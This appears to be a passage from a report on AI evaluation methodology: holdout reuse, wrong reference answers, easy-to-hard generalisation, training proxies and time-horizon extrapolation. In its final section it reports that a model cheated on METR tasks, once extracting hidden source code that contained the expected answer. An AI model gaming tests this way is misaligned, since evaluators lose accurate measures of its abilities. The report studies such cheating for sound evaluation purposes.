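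$$1-(1-0.048)^{20}\approx 0.63$$

The developer then reports about 90% accuracy for a system that will answer 80% of new questions correctly. Real variants usually share many of their errors, which makes this gap smaller. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the gap falls from about ten points to about five.

When developers choose among twenty fixed variants, a statistician who knows the number can correct for the selection. More often, developers look at a score, change the system and test again, which is harder to correct for. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes this in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many models and see each score on the same holdout set (data kept back for testing). Scores on the public leaderboard can keep rising while the models' true performance stays the same.

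In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with pure noise. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They set aside half of the examples as a holdout set and built a classifier from the 500 attributes that seemed most predictive, using only attributes whose correlation with the label also appeared in the holdout set. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set because they had already used that set to choose the attributes.

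### Sealed questions and limited feedback

The simplest protection is to withhold some of the questions from developers. Developers can use 30 of the 50 questions as often as they like, while an independent evaluator keeps the other 20 and tests only the final variant on them. Testing on fewer questions makes the estimate less precise. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 20 questions is about nine points. If the result is disappointing and the developer picks another variant in response, those 20 questions are no longer a fresh test.

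The funder of a test may have access to its answers, so it matters who holds the part kept secret. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems, for which it receives only the statements. A company with the statements could still pay mathematicians to solve them, so keeping the statements secret as well gives stronger protection.

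An evaluator can also limit the number of tests and what developers learn from each one. A list of the questions a system failed lets developers work on those specific questions. An overall score gives them much less information, and a pass or fail against a threshold agreed in advance gives them even less. The evaluator should log every test so that readers of the final score know how many variants the developer tried.

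Dwork and colleagues turned the idea of limited feedback into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee, the reusable holdout. Adapted to reference questions, it works as follows:

1. The developer measures a variant on the open questions and submits it.
2. The evaluator's program compares that score with the score on the sealed questions.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the program returns only the open score, which the developer already knows.
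4. If they differ by more, the program returns the sealed score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The developer learns something new only when a variant has overfitted to the open questions, and even then the noise hides the exact result. Hardt writes that the number of times the holdout can be used grows roughly with the square of its size. This limit applies specifically to tests that detect overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this limit as a limitation of the method and proposes an alternative.

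A collection of 50 questions is far too small for the guarantee. For 20 variants, a tolerance of ten points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than a million sealed questions, even if no variant overfits. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's values for direct use, and looser settings worked in their experiment, but that experiment still used a holdout set of 10,000 examples. With 30 open and 20 sealed questions, chance typically produces a gap of about 12 points between the open and sealed scores, which is as large as the overfitting in the example above. For slow-to-check tasks, one final test on sealed questions is more practical.

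Eventually the evaluator has to replace questions. Replacing ten a year takes 400 expert hours if each takes 40, and the evaluator can give the retired questions to developers for practice. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator should run at least one earlier system on both sets before comparing scores across years. Open problems such as Epoch AI's have no stored answer to leak, but they need a program that can check solutions, and few tasks that are slow for humans to check allow one.

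### When the reference answer is wrong

Expert review does not guarantee correct reference answers. When Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the correction of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

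According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, scores rose for all the models after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. One would expect this if the wrong reference answers had lowered every model's score to a similar degree. A collection with many errors may therefore still help decide which of two systems is better, even though its scores are a poor estimate of either system's reliability.

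OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a similar problem in the tests that decide whether a fix is correct. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI later had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix does not need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description did not mention. The best system at the time scored 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of its remaining failures.

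OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Some of these errors made systems look better than they were. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

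### Correcting a score for wrong answers

If the evaluator knows roughly how many reference answers are wrong, it is possible to correct the score. Take yes/no questions, and let $a$ be the system's true accuracy and $e$ the share of reference answers that are wrong. The system's answer matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy $m$ is

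$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

A system that scores 82% against references with a 10% error rate is therefore correct $(0.82-0.10)/0.80 = 90\%$ of the time. If questions have many possible answers, a wrong system will rarely match a wrong reference by chance, so its true accuracy is approximately $m/(1-e)$, where $m$ is the measured score and $e$ is the reference error rate. This gives 91% in the example.

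The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 50 questions, the standard error rises from 5.4 points to 6.8, even if the evaluator knows $e$ exactly. In practice $e$ is also an estimate, and the system's true accuracy would be 86% if $e$ were 5% but 96% if it were 15%. The first estimate of the error rate for FrontierMath was far off.

A more serious problem is that the system and the investigators may make the same mistakes. Both may have relied on the same faulty paper, or the investigators may have used a similar AI system to draft their answer. Suppose again that 10% of the references are wrong and the system matches 82% of them. Then 72% of the system's answers are right if it repeats every wrong reference answer, and 92% are right if it repeats none. The formula's 90% is near the top of this range, and the evaluator cannot tell from the score alone where in the range the system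 falls.

A score that is too high is a warning sign. If 10% of the references are wrong, a perfect system would score 90%. If a system scores 95%, the formula gives an accuracy of 106%, which is impossible. Unless the score is due to luck, either the references are better than the evaluator thought or the system makes some of the same mistakes.

### Re-examining answers without bias

When a system disagrees with a reference answer, an adjudicator who took no part in the original investigation should decide which is right, without knowing which answer is which. Someone who knows that one answer took experts 46 hours may defer to it, and someone who knows that the other came from an AI system may look harder for faults in it. The evaluator can present the two answers in random order and, because AI systems often have a recognisable style, in the same format, with a short statement of the conclusion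 and reasons for each. The adjudicator should be able to judge both answers wrong or both acceptable.

OpenAI used a partial version of this in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers judged each task for themselves before they saw the AI system's analysis, but they knew which solution was the reference.

Adjudicators also need to examine some of the cases in which the system and the reference agree. Otherwise, corrections can only raise the score. Suppose the system matches the reference on 41 of 50 questions, and five references are wrong. The system answered three of those five correctly and made the same mistake as the reference on the other two. An evaluator who re-examines only the nine disagreements will correct three references and raise the score from 82% to 88%. The true score is 84%, because two of the answers that matched the reference are also wrong.

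OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only problems that its model often failed. The audit found that some correct fixes counted as failures, but it did not measure how many incorrect fixes passed.

At 40 hours each, re-examining the nine disagreements takes 360 hours, and checking a random sample of ten agreements takes another 400. A sample of ten has only a 43% chance of including at least one of the two shared mistakes, and a sample of 20 has a 74% chance. If money is short, the evaluator can add the agreements that look most doubtful, such as those where the system reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The evaluator should count these separately, because only the random sample shows how common shared mistakes are.

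Some cases will remain borderline. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that this happened when expert graders judged AI proofs. The evaluator can give the score both with and without such cases. After changing any reference answers, the evaluator should rescore earlier systems against the corrected answers, so that a correction is not mistaken for progress.

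## Measuring how training on easy and medium cases carries over to hard ones

Developers rarely have enough graded examples of slow-to-check tasks to train a system on. At 40 expert hours each, even 500 examples would take 20,000 hours to grade. Developers instead train on easier cases that people or programs can grade quickly, and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. An evaluator can measure how much carries over by training a model only on easier cases and then scoring it on a small set of hard reference questions.

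The result depends on what counts as easy and hard, so the evaluator has to rank the questions before training anything.

### Ranking questions by difficulty

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, say a question can be hard for people because it requires specialist knowledge or a lot of time, leaves them unsure of their answer, divides experts, or needs a costly method such as an experiment. They used six human measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required (from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim), question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. By almost every measure, models did worse on harder questions. But the measures correlated only weakly with each other, so a question that is hard by one measure may be easy by another.

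Records of people's attempts give a finer ranking. Ding, Deng and colleagues ranked the mathematics competition problems in *Easy2Hard-Bench* by the share of students who solved each one. For chess puzzles and programming problems, they treated each attempt as a game between the person and the problem, so a problem's rating depends on the strength of the people who solved it and of those who failed.

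Item response theory, a method from educational testing, applies the same idea to exams. Its simplest version gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if two units higher. A program takes a record of who answered which questions correctly and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. For multiple-choice questions, Ding and colleagues add a term for lucky guesses, which raises the 50% to 62.5% when there are four options.

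Question difficulty can also be estimated from how AI models perform. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for six benchmarks, using the published results of more than 4,000 models on each. Evaluators of slow-to-check work have far less data. Grading 20 systems' answers to 50 reference questions would take 1,000 hours, even at one hour per answer, so these evaluators will usually have to rely on human measures of difficulty.

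### When people and models find different questions hard

Kordi and colleagues found that their model-based measures of difficulty mostly had little relation to the human measures. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH (competition mathematics problems) and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K (school word problems). In MATH, the number of steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models (−0.08).

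One reason is that models do poorly on some tasks people find easy, such as counting, but can recall facts that few people know. A college chemistry question may therefore be easy for a model trained on many chemistry textbooks, while a simple puzzle in an unfamiliar form may be hard.

This can make easy-to-hard generalisation look better than it is. If many of the questions that people call hard are no harder for the model than its training questions, a good score on them doesn't require much generalisation. A model-based ranking can also mislead, because capable models fail questions whose reference answers are wrong, and the formula then rates those questions as very difficult.

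How hard a question is for humans still matters because it determines which questions people can label cheaply, and so which ones developers can train on. The evaluator can use this difficulty to divide the questions into easy, medium and hard, then check whether the results differ between the hard questions that models usually get right and those they usually get wrong.

### The procedure

The evaluator first sets aside the hard test questions and then runs four versions of the same model:

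1. Test the untrained model, meaning the model without any training for this experiment, on the medium and hard questions.
2. Train a copy on easy cases and test it on the medium and hard questions.
3. Train another copy on easy and medium cases together and test it on the hard questions.
4. Train a further copy on hard cases with good labels and test it on different hard questions. Its score is the hard-trained ceiling.

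The trained copies should get the same number of examples and the same kind of training, so that only the difficulty of the examples differs. The evaluator should choose settings, such as when to stop training, without looking at the hard test scores.

Hase and colleagues summarise the result as the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the gain from training on hard data that training on easy data also achieves:

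$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy-trained}-\text{untrained}}{\text{hard-trained}-\text{untrained}}$$

Suppose that on the hard test questions, the untrained model scores 50%, the easy-trained model 66% and the hard-trained model 70%. The SGR is then (66 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 80%. If a model trained on easy and medium cases scores 68%, its SGR is 90%, so replacing some of the easy cases with medium ones closes half of the remaining gap.

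SGR is different from accuracy. The system in the example has an SGR of 80% but is right 66% of the time. A model whose accuracy rises from 5% to 20% with easy training, when hard training would have raised it to 22%, has an SGR of 88% but still gets four out of five questions wrong.

The overall figure can also hide the difference between human and model difficulty. Suppose that models usually get 30 of the 50 hard questions right and usually fail the other 20:

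| Correct answers | 30 questions easy for models | 20 questions hard for models | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Easy-trained | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Hard-trained | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| SGR | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The 60% is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know about work that the system finds difficult.

### What 50 hard questions can show

Measuring the hard-trained ceiling requires hard questions for training, and the evaluator has only 50. One solution is to put worked examples in the model's prompt instead of changing the model. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten examples and found diminishing returns from adding more. For each test question, the evaluator can draw ten examples from the other 49. If comparing each answer with the reference takes one hour, scoring all four versions on the 50 questions takes 200 hours.

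The resulting SGR is very imprecise. In the example above, one more correct answer from the easy-trained model would raise the SGR from 80% to 90%. Its standard error is about 43 points if the three models' errors are independent, and about 21 points if the correlation between their errors is 0.75. Even with that correlation, a standard error of ten points would require about 230 hard questions, or more than 9,000 expert hours.

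The estimate becomes useless when training on hard cases barely helps. If the untrained model scores 68% and the hard-trained model 70%, they differ by a single answer, and an easy-trained model can have an SGR of 0% or 200% by luck. With so few questions, the evaluator should report the raw scores as well as the ratio and read the answers that only the hard-trained model got right. Those answers may show which skill the easy-trained model did not learn.

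### Weak labels and easy questions

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Some of these labels are wrong, so the strong model does well only if it learns the task without learning the mistakes.

Weak labels and easy questions are different ways to save expert time. In the running example, an evaluator could get weak labels by asking reviewers to spend one hour on each hard report and accepting that some verdicts will be wrong. Or the reviewers could label only simple reports that they can judge correctly in an hour, so that the model learns from correct answers to easier questions.

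For weak labels, the usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 72% after training on its labels, and correct labels would have brought the strong model to 80%, the PGR is 60%.

Hase and colleagues point out that a strong model may outperform the weak one without any training. If the strong model in this example already scored 70%, the weak labels added only two of the ten points that correct labels would have added, a recovery of 20%. The untrained strong model is therefore the right baseline for measuring what the training achieved.

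### Early results that favoured easy training data

Hase and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalisation on four sets of questions: school science, high school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge requiring several steps, and school word problems. They mainly used Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They either put eight or ten examples in its prompt or used lighter forms of training on 160 examples.

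With examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on all six combinations of dataset and human measure in the main results. Training on easy cases was nearly as good as training on hard ones for school science and college questions.

The evidence is much stronger for some datasets than for others. When the team ranked school science questions by grade, the SGR was 96%, give or take ten points. For the general-knowledge questions it was 72%, give or take 93 points, even with 427 hard test questions. The paper calls the results statistically significant, but its appendix gives a p-value of 0.079 for two of the six, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

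Because hard cases cost more to label, the team also tested whether the money is better spent on easy ones. Assuming that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, they found that training on easy examples gave better scores on hard questions more often than not. For work that is slow to check, a hard example may cost closer to 40 times as much. Easy data also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A model trained on hard questions that reviewers judged in a hurry is therefore not a reliable upper bound for performance on hard questions.

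The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science and mathematics questions, the SGR was 97% with high school examples, 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples. The 3rd- and 8th-grade examples came from another dataset, so difficulty may not explain the whole decline.

Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions and answers before. If so, the easy examples may only have prompted the models to repeat memorised answers.

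Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained graders on easier mathematics problems and applied them to harder ones. According to Kordi and colleagues, models trained to solve easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but reward models, which score answers, could generalise. This is plausible for mathematics, where checking one step of a long proof may be no harder than checking one step of a short proof. But a grader of research reports also has to notice omissions, such as a trial the writers never found, and checking each step would not reveal them.

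### Later results that were less favourable

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) tested reinforcement learning, a now common way to train models to reason by rewarding correct answers. The study divided mathematics problems into five difficulty levels, trained a separate model on each level and tested every model on all five. Models trained on easier problems struggled with harder ones, although those trained on harder problems did well on easier ones. The performance gap between the model trained on a given level and the average of the other four models widened as the level became more difficult.

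The models' average scores across all five levels were nearly identical, so the averages didn't show this pattern. For example, a model that scores 95% on easy problems, 80% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones averages 75%, as does one that scores 85%, 78% and 62%.

This experiment probably overstates the gap, because the team tested each model on the same problems it had trained on. Doing so made a large difference in another of their experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given answers) on standard question-and-answer pairs from MATH. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.2% on the test problems after training on them, but only 23.6% after training on separate problems. With reinforcement learning, both scores were about 74%, so the distortion in the five-level experiment may be smaller. But those scores were averaged over all levels, so results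 on the hardest problems could still be distorted.

Chen and colleagues also tested models on a set with equal numbers of problems from each level. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best. However, they had used the same set to choose which saved version of each model to report, which may have raised the scores.

Kordi and colleagues published a broader test in November 2025. They sorted the examples in each of the six benchmarks by model-based difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

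Gains were usually largest on groups similar in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the difference grew. Sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on nearby groups, but its performance quickly declined in the harder half. Results also varied between benchmarks. On school science, training made almost no difference, whichever group the model trained on. On school word problems, Qwen models generalised moderately well, while Llama models mostly did not.

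These results do not directly contradict an SGR of 80%, because Kordi and colleagues measured the gain over the untrained model and did not compare it with the gain from training on the same hard group. If training on easy questions adds nothing on hard ones, training on hard questions might add nothing either. But the larger gains between neighbouring groups suggest that this does not fully explain the results. The smallest benchmark also had only 756 questions, or about 76 per group, so each score near 50% had a standard error of almost six percentage points.

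### When the form of the task changes too

Hard cases often differ from easy ones in form as well as difficulty. For example, a developer may train a system on short exam questions and then use it to write research reports. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of form and difficulty in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*

The main task was to find the shortest time needed to complete a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel. Each problem appeared in ordinary language, as a graph of steps and connections, and as computer code. Models trained on graphs or code did well on new problems in that form but did not reliably improve on the same problems in ordinary language. One model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps, as if nothing could run in parallel.

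The team then trained models on 802 simpler problems and tested them on more complex ones in the same form. Most kinds of training helped here, but fine-tuning on final answers without any reasoning did not. Reinforcement learning generalised best.

A model can apparently use a procedure on longer problems but still fail to recognise that the procedure applies when the wording changes. An evaluator should therefore use easy cases in the same form as the hard ones. For the report on sixty clinical trials, an easy case could be a report on three trials, with the same instructions and the same kind of conclusion. A multiple-choice question about trial design would differ in form as well as difficulty.

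Some training on problems in their final form can help a lot. A small model that trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language scored 78.2% on the language problems. It scored 69.8% after an equal amount of training on ordinary language alone, and 43.1% when it trained on language first and graphs second.

### What could explain the different results

The experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

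| Study | Difficulty ranking | Training | Performance on harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures | A few examples in the prompt, or light training on 160 | Usually close to hard-trained models |
| Chen and colleagues | Five levels of mathematics problems | Reinforcement learning on one level | Easy-trained models struggled |
| Kordi and colleagues | Results of thousands of models | Full fine-tuning on one tenth of a benchmark | Gains faded with distance |
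| Lin and colleagues | Size of the planning problem | Four methods | Improved, except with answers alone |

One likely explanation is that training brings out knowledge a model already has rather than teaching it something new. Hase and colleagues favour this explanation for their results. Eight examples raised Llama-2-70b's score on school word problems from 4.8% to 56.2%. That is too few to teach a model arithmetic, so it must already have had most of the skill, and the examples showed it how to use it. Easy examples may do this as well as hard ones.

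They also checked whether the examples only taught the model the answer format. They tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format, and scores still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the only cause. An evaluator can run this check with little extra work by adding a fifth version of the model.

Most of Hase and colleagues' results come from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to answer questions. The other three teams started from models that had also been trained to answer questions. These models had probably already learned to use much of their knowledge, so more training had to teach them something new. Current commercial systems have had even more training of this kind, so the other teams' less favourable results are probably a better guide to them, although the models in those experiments were much smaller.

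Hase and colleagues mostly compared two or three broad groups, which can overlap in difficulty for a model. Kordi and colleagues compared ten narrow groups, with much larger differences between the extremes. Both teams found that generalisation can weaken as the difference in difficulty between training and test cases grows. Medium cases are therefore valuable, but when Hase and colleagues trained on them instead of easy cases, scores on hard questions were often only slightly better.

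The training method explains some of the remaining disagreement. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on standard question-and-answer pairs, its score on MATH fell from 68.8% to 23.6%. An evaluator who saw only the final score might blame the difficulty of the test questions, when the training had damaged the model's performance on the whole benchmark. Testing the easy-trained model on new easy questions as well would reveal the damage. But a better training method is not always enough, since Chen and colleagues' easy-trained models still struggled with harder problems after reinforcement learning.

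Model size made little difference in these experiments. Hase and colleagues found an SGR near 100% on college questions for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Kordi and colleagues found similarly limited generalisation in models with 1 to 14 billion. These results may not hold for much larger systems, so evaluators should run the procedure on the system they are evaluating where possible.

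### Training proxies and true tasks

When developers have no easier version of the task they care about, they may train on a different task that is easier to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues call the substitute a training proxy and the intended task the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

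A system that predicts those results well may have learned what makes models behave honestly, or only how they behave in those tests. If the tests miss a kind of dishonesty, training on their results will not teach the system to look for it.

Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can validate a training proxy for a task that nobody can score. They also doubt that training on more and more tasks with checkable answers will eventually be enough. Models' good writing, for example, is weak evidence that skills from checkable tasks carry over to tasks people judge badly, because people can judge writing and developers could therefore train models on it directly. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only questions that people had labelled reliably, and that their results may not apply to unsolved scientific questions.

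For slow-to-check tasks the objection is weaker, because an evaluator can measure performance on the true task a few dozen times. Suppose a developer trains a system to predict the results of individual clinical trials, as a proxy for judging whether sixty trials support a conclusion. The evaluator tests it on the same 50 reference questions before and after the training, and the score rises from 30 correct answers to 40, with 12 answers changing from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If the training had no effect, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so the result is good evidence that training on the proxy helped.

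A small improvement is much harder to detect. If five answers improved and two got worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The developer also cannot trust the best score after trying many proxies on the same 50 questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research to compare proxies as well.

A successful test shows only how the system performs under the test's conditions. According to Bowkis and colleagues, once people start using the system, the proxy must stay closely linked to the true task and the system must continue to perform well. This worries them less than finding a good proxy, partly because developers can continue training on data from actual use. A test on 50 questions also does not show how the system will do on questions harder than all of them.

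Spending longer on checking does not help when even 400 hours would not establish which answers are right. Reviewers can grade 50 answers to a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, but their grades may measure only how convincing the answers are. If training on a proxy made the system more persuasive but no more accurate, its score would rise and the proxy would appear to work.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to deal with this. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result without measuring it, or they could find better ways to judge the true task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing such methods on tasks that are hard for non-experts to judge but easy for experts. Non-experts would supervise the system, and experts would then check whether it had learned the task or only how to convince the non-experts. A method that passes this test could still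 fail on a task where the experts are wrong too.

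## Estimating reliability beyond the hardest cases anyone has checked

Developers may want to use a system on tasks harder than any that experts have checked. An evaluator can measure how quickly the system's success rate falls as tasks get harder, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the harder tasks. The resulting estimate depends heavily on a few results for the hardest checked tasks and on which curve the evaluator chooses.

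### Extending a success curve

Evaluators can measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks, 88% of four-hour tasks and 75% of 16-hour tasks, and its developers want to use it on work that would take a person 64 hours.

A straight line through the success rates would eventually fall below zero. Evaluators therefore usually convert each success rate $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which have no upper or lower limit. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and the three rates in the example become 2.94, 1.99 and 1.10. Each group of tasks is four times as long as the one before, so the evaluator can number the groups $x = 0, 1, 2$, which makes 64 hours $x = 3$. If all three points count equally, the best straight line is

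$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.93 - 0.92x$$

At $x = 3$ the log-odds are 0.17, which is a success rate of about 54%.

The same line shows how long a task can be at each level of reliability. It crosses 50% at about 82 hours, 80% at ten hours and 90% at three hours. For someone who needs a correct answer nine times in ten, the relevant figure is therefore three hours, not 82.

The 54% prediction for 64 hours is much less certain than it looks. If the 16-hour figure comes from 15 successes in 20 tasks, its 95% interval runs from 53% to 89%. Moving that figure to either end of its interval, while keeping the other two fixed, changes the prediction to about 24% or 81%.

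The prediction also assumes that the success rate keeps falling in the same way. Other curves fit the same three results almost as well:

| Assumption | Fitted success at 1, 4 and 16 hours | Prediction at 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds fall equally with each fourfold increase in time | 95%, 88%, 75% | 54% |
| The success rate falls equally with each fourfold increase in time | 96%, 86%, 76% | 66% |
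| Log-odds fall equally with each extra hour | 94%, 91%, 74% | 1% |

Even with 100 tasks in each of the two shorter groups, the evaluator could not reject any of these curves on the data alone. Another approach treats a 64-hour task as four 16-hour tasks that must all succeed, which gives $0.75^4$, or 32%. This is probably too pessimistic for the example system, because the same reasoning applied to the four-hour result would have predicted 60% for 16-hour tasks, below the observed 75%.

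If experts can check any 64-hour tasks, the evaluator should have them check some. At 40 hours per check, checking ten tasks takes 400 of the 2,000 expert hours. If the system gets five right, the interval for its success rate runs from 24% to 76%. That is about as wide as the range from the extended line, but it does not depend on the choice of curve.

### Hiding the hard results

Before relying on a curve, the evaluator can test it on results that are already available:

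1. Write down which curve to use.
2. Set aside the results for the hardest group of checked tasks.
3. Fit the curve to the easier groups and predict the hidden results.
4. Record the size of the error and whether the prediction was too high or too low.

In the example, the evaluator hides the 16-hour results. The first curve in the table predicts 74%, the second 81% and the third 14%. The system scored 75%, so the first curve looks very accurate and the third looks badly wrong.

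However, part of this is luck. With 100 tasks in each of the shorter groups, chance alone could have put the first curve's prediction between about 39% and 93%. The third curve is even more sensitive to chance, so its error of 61 points does not rule that curve out.

Repeating the test on earlier systems gives better evidence. At one hour per answer, scoring ten earlier systems on 20 hard reference questions takes 200 hours. The systems share questions, so their errors are not independent, but a curve that is too optimistic for nine of the ten is probably too optimistic for the next one. The jump from the easier tasks to the hidden ones should also be as large as the jump from the hidden ones to the new tasks. Predicting results on 16-hour tasks from results on four-hour tasks tests a fourfold increase, which is weak support for a tenfold extrapolation to 160-hour tasks.

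In his Redwood Research post on deferring to AI systems, Greenblatt proposes a similar test for training methods. Developers would vary the length of the training tasks and how well people supervise them, then measure how the system behaves on tasks that are longer or harder to check. Ideally, they could graph the results and predict behaviour at full scale, though he doubts the results will be that clean. Developers could also use a weak check to choose between methods, then score the chosen method with a better, more expensive check. If the score drops by more than chance errors would explain, they have selected a method that exploits the weak check.

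Forecasts that extend a trend over time can be wrong in either direction. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier forecast of the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Forecasters using data up to April 2026 expected this length to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but GPT-6 Astra was already at about 30 minutes in September 2026. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the paper notes that the curve used for the estimate becomes less appropriate when a model passes nearly everything.

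### METR's time horizons

The best-known use of such curves comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

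METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve to the agent's success against the logarithm of human time, as in the first row of the table above. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

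A two-hour horizon means a model succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. How hard a task is for a model therefore depends heavily on things other than how long it takes people. Because repeated attempts at the same task often give the same result, six attempts at one task provide much less information about a model's reliability than one attempt at each of six tasks.

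METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the suite must include tasks the model fails, because otherwise the estimate has no upper bound. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

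The choice of tasks affects the estimates even for shorter horizons. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. Most of the new estimates were within the intervals of the old ones, which were wide.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June depended on how it scored cheating. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Tabbit (2026), a secondary source, also gives an estimate of 71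 hours under a third treatment, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these values reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

A few cases of cheating on the longest tasks can greatly change the prediction. Suppose the example system cheated in three of its 15 successes on 16-hour tasks. The predicted success rate on 64-hour tasks is 54% if the evaluator counts these three as successes, 47% if the evaluator drops them, and 32% if the evaluator counts them as failures. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results. Someone who wants to know how often the system will succeed without cheating should count cheating as failure.

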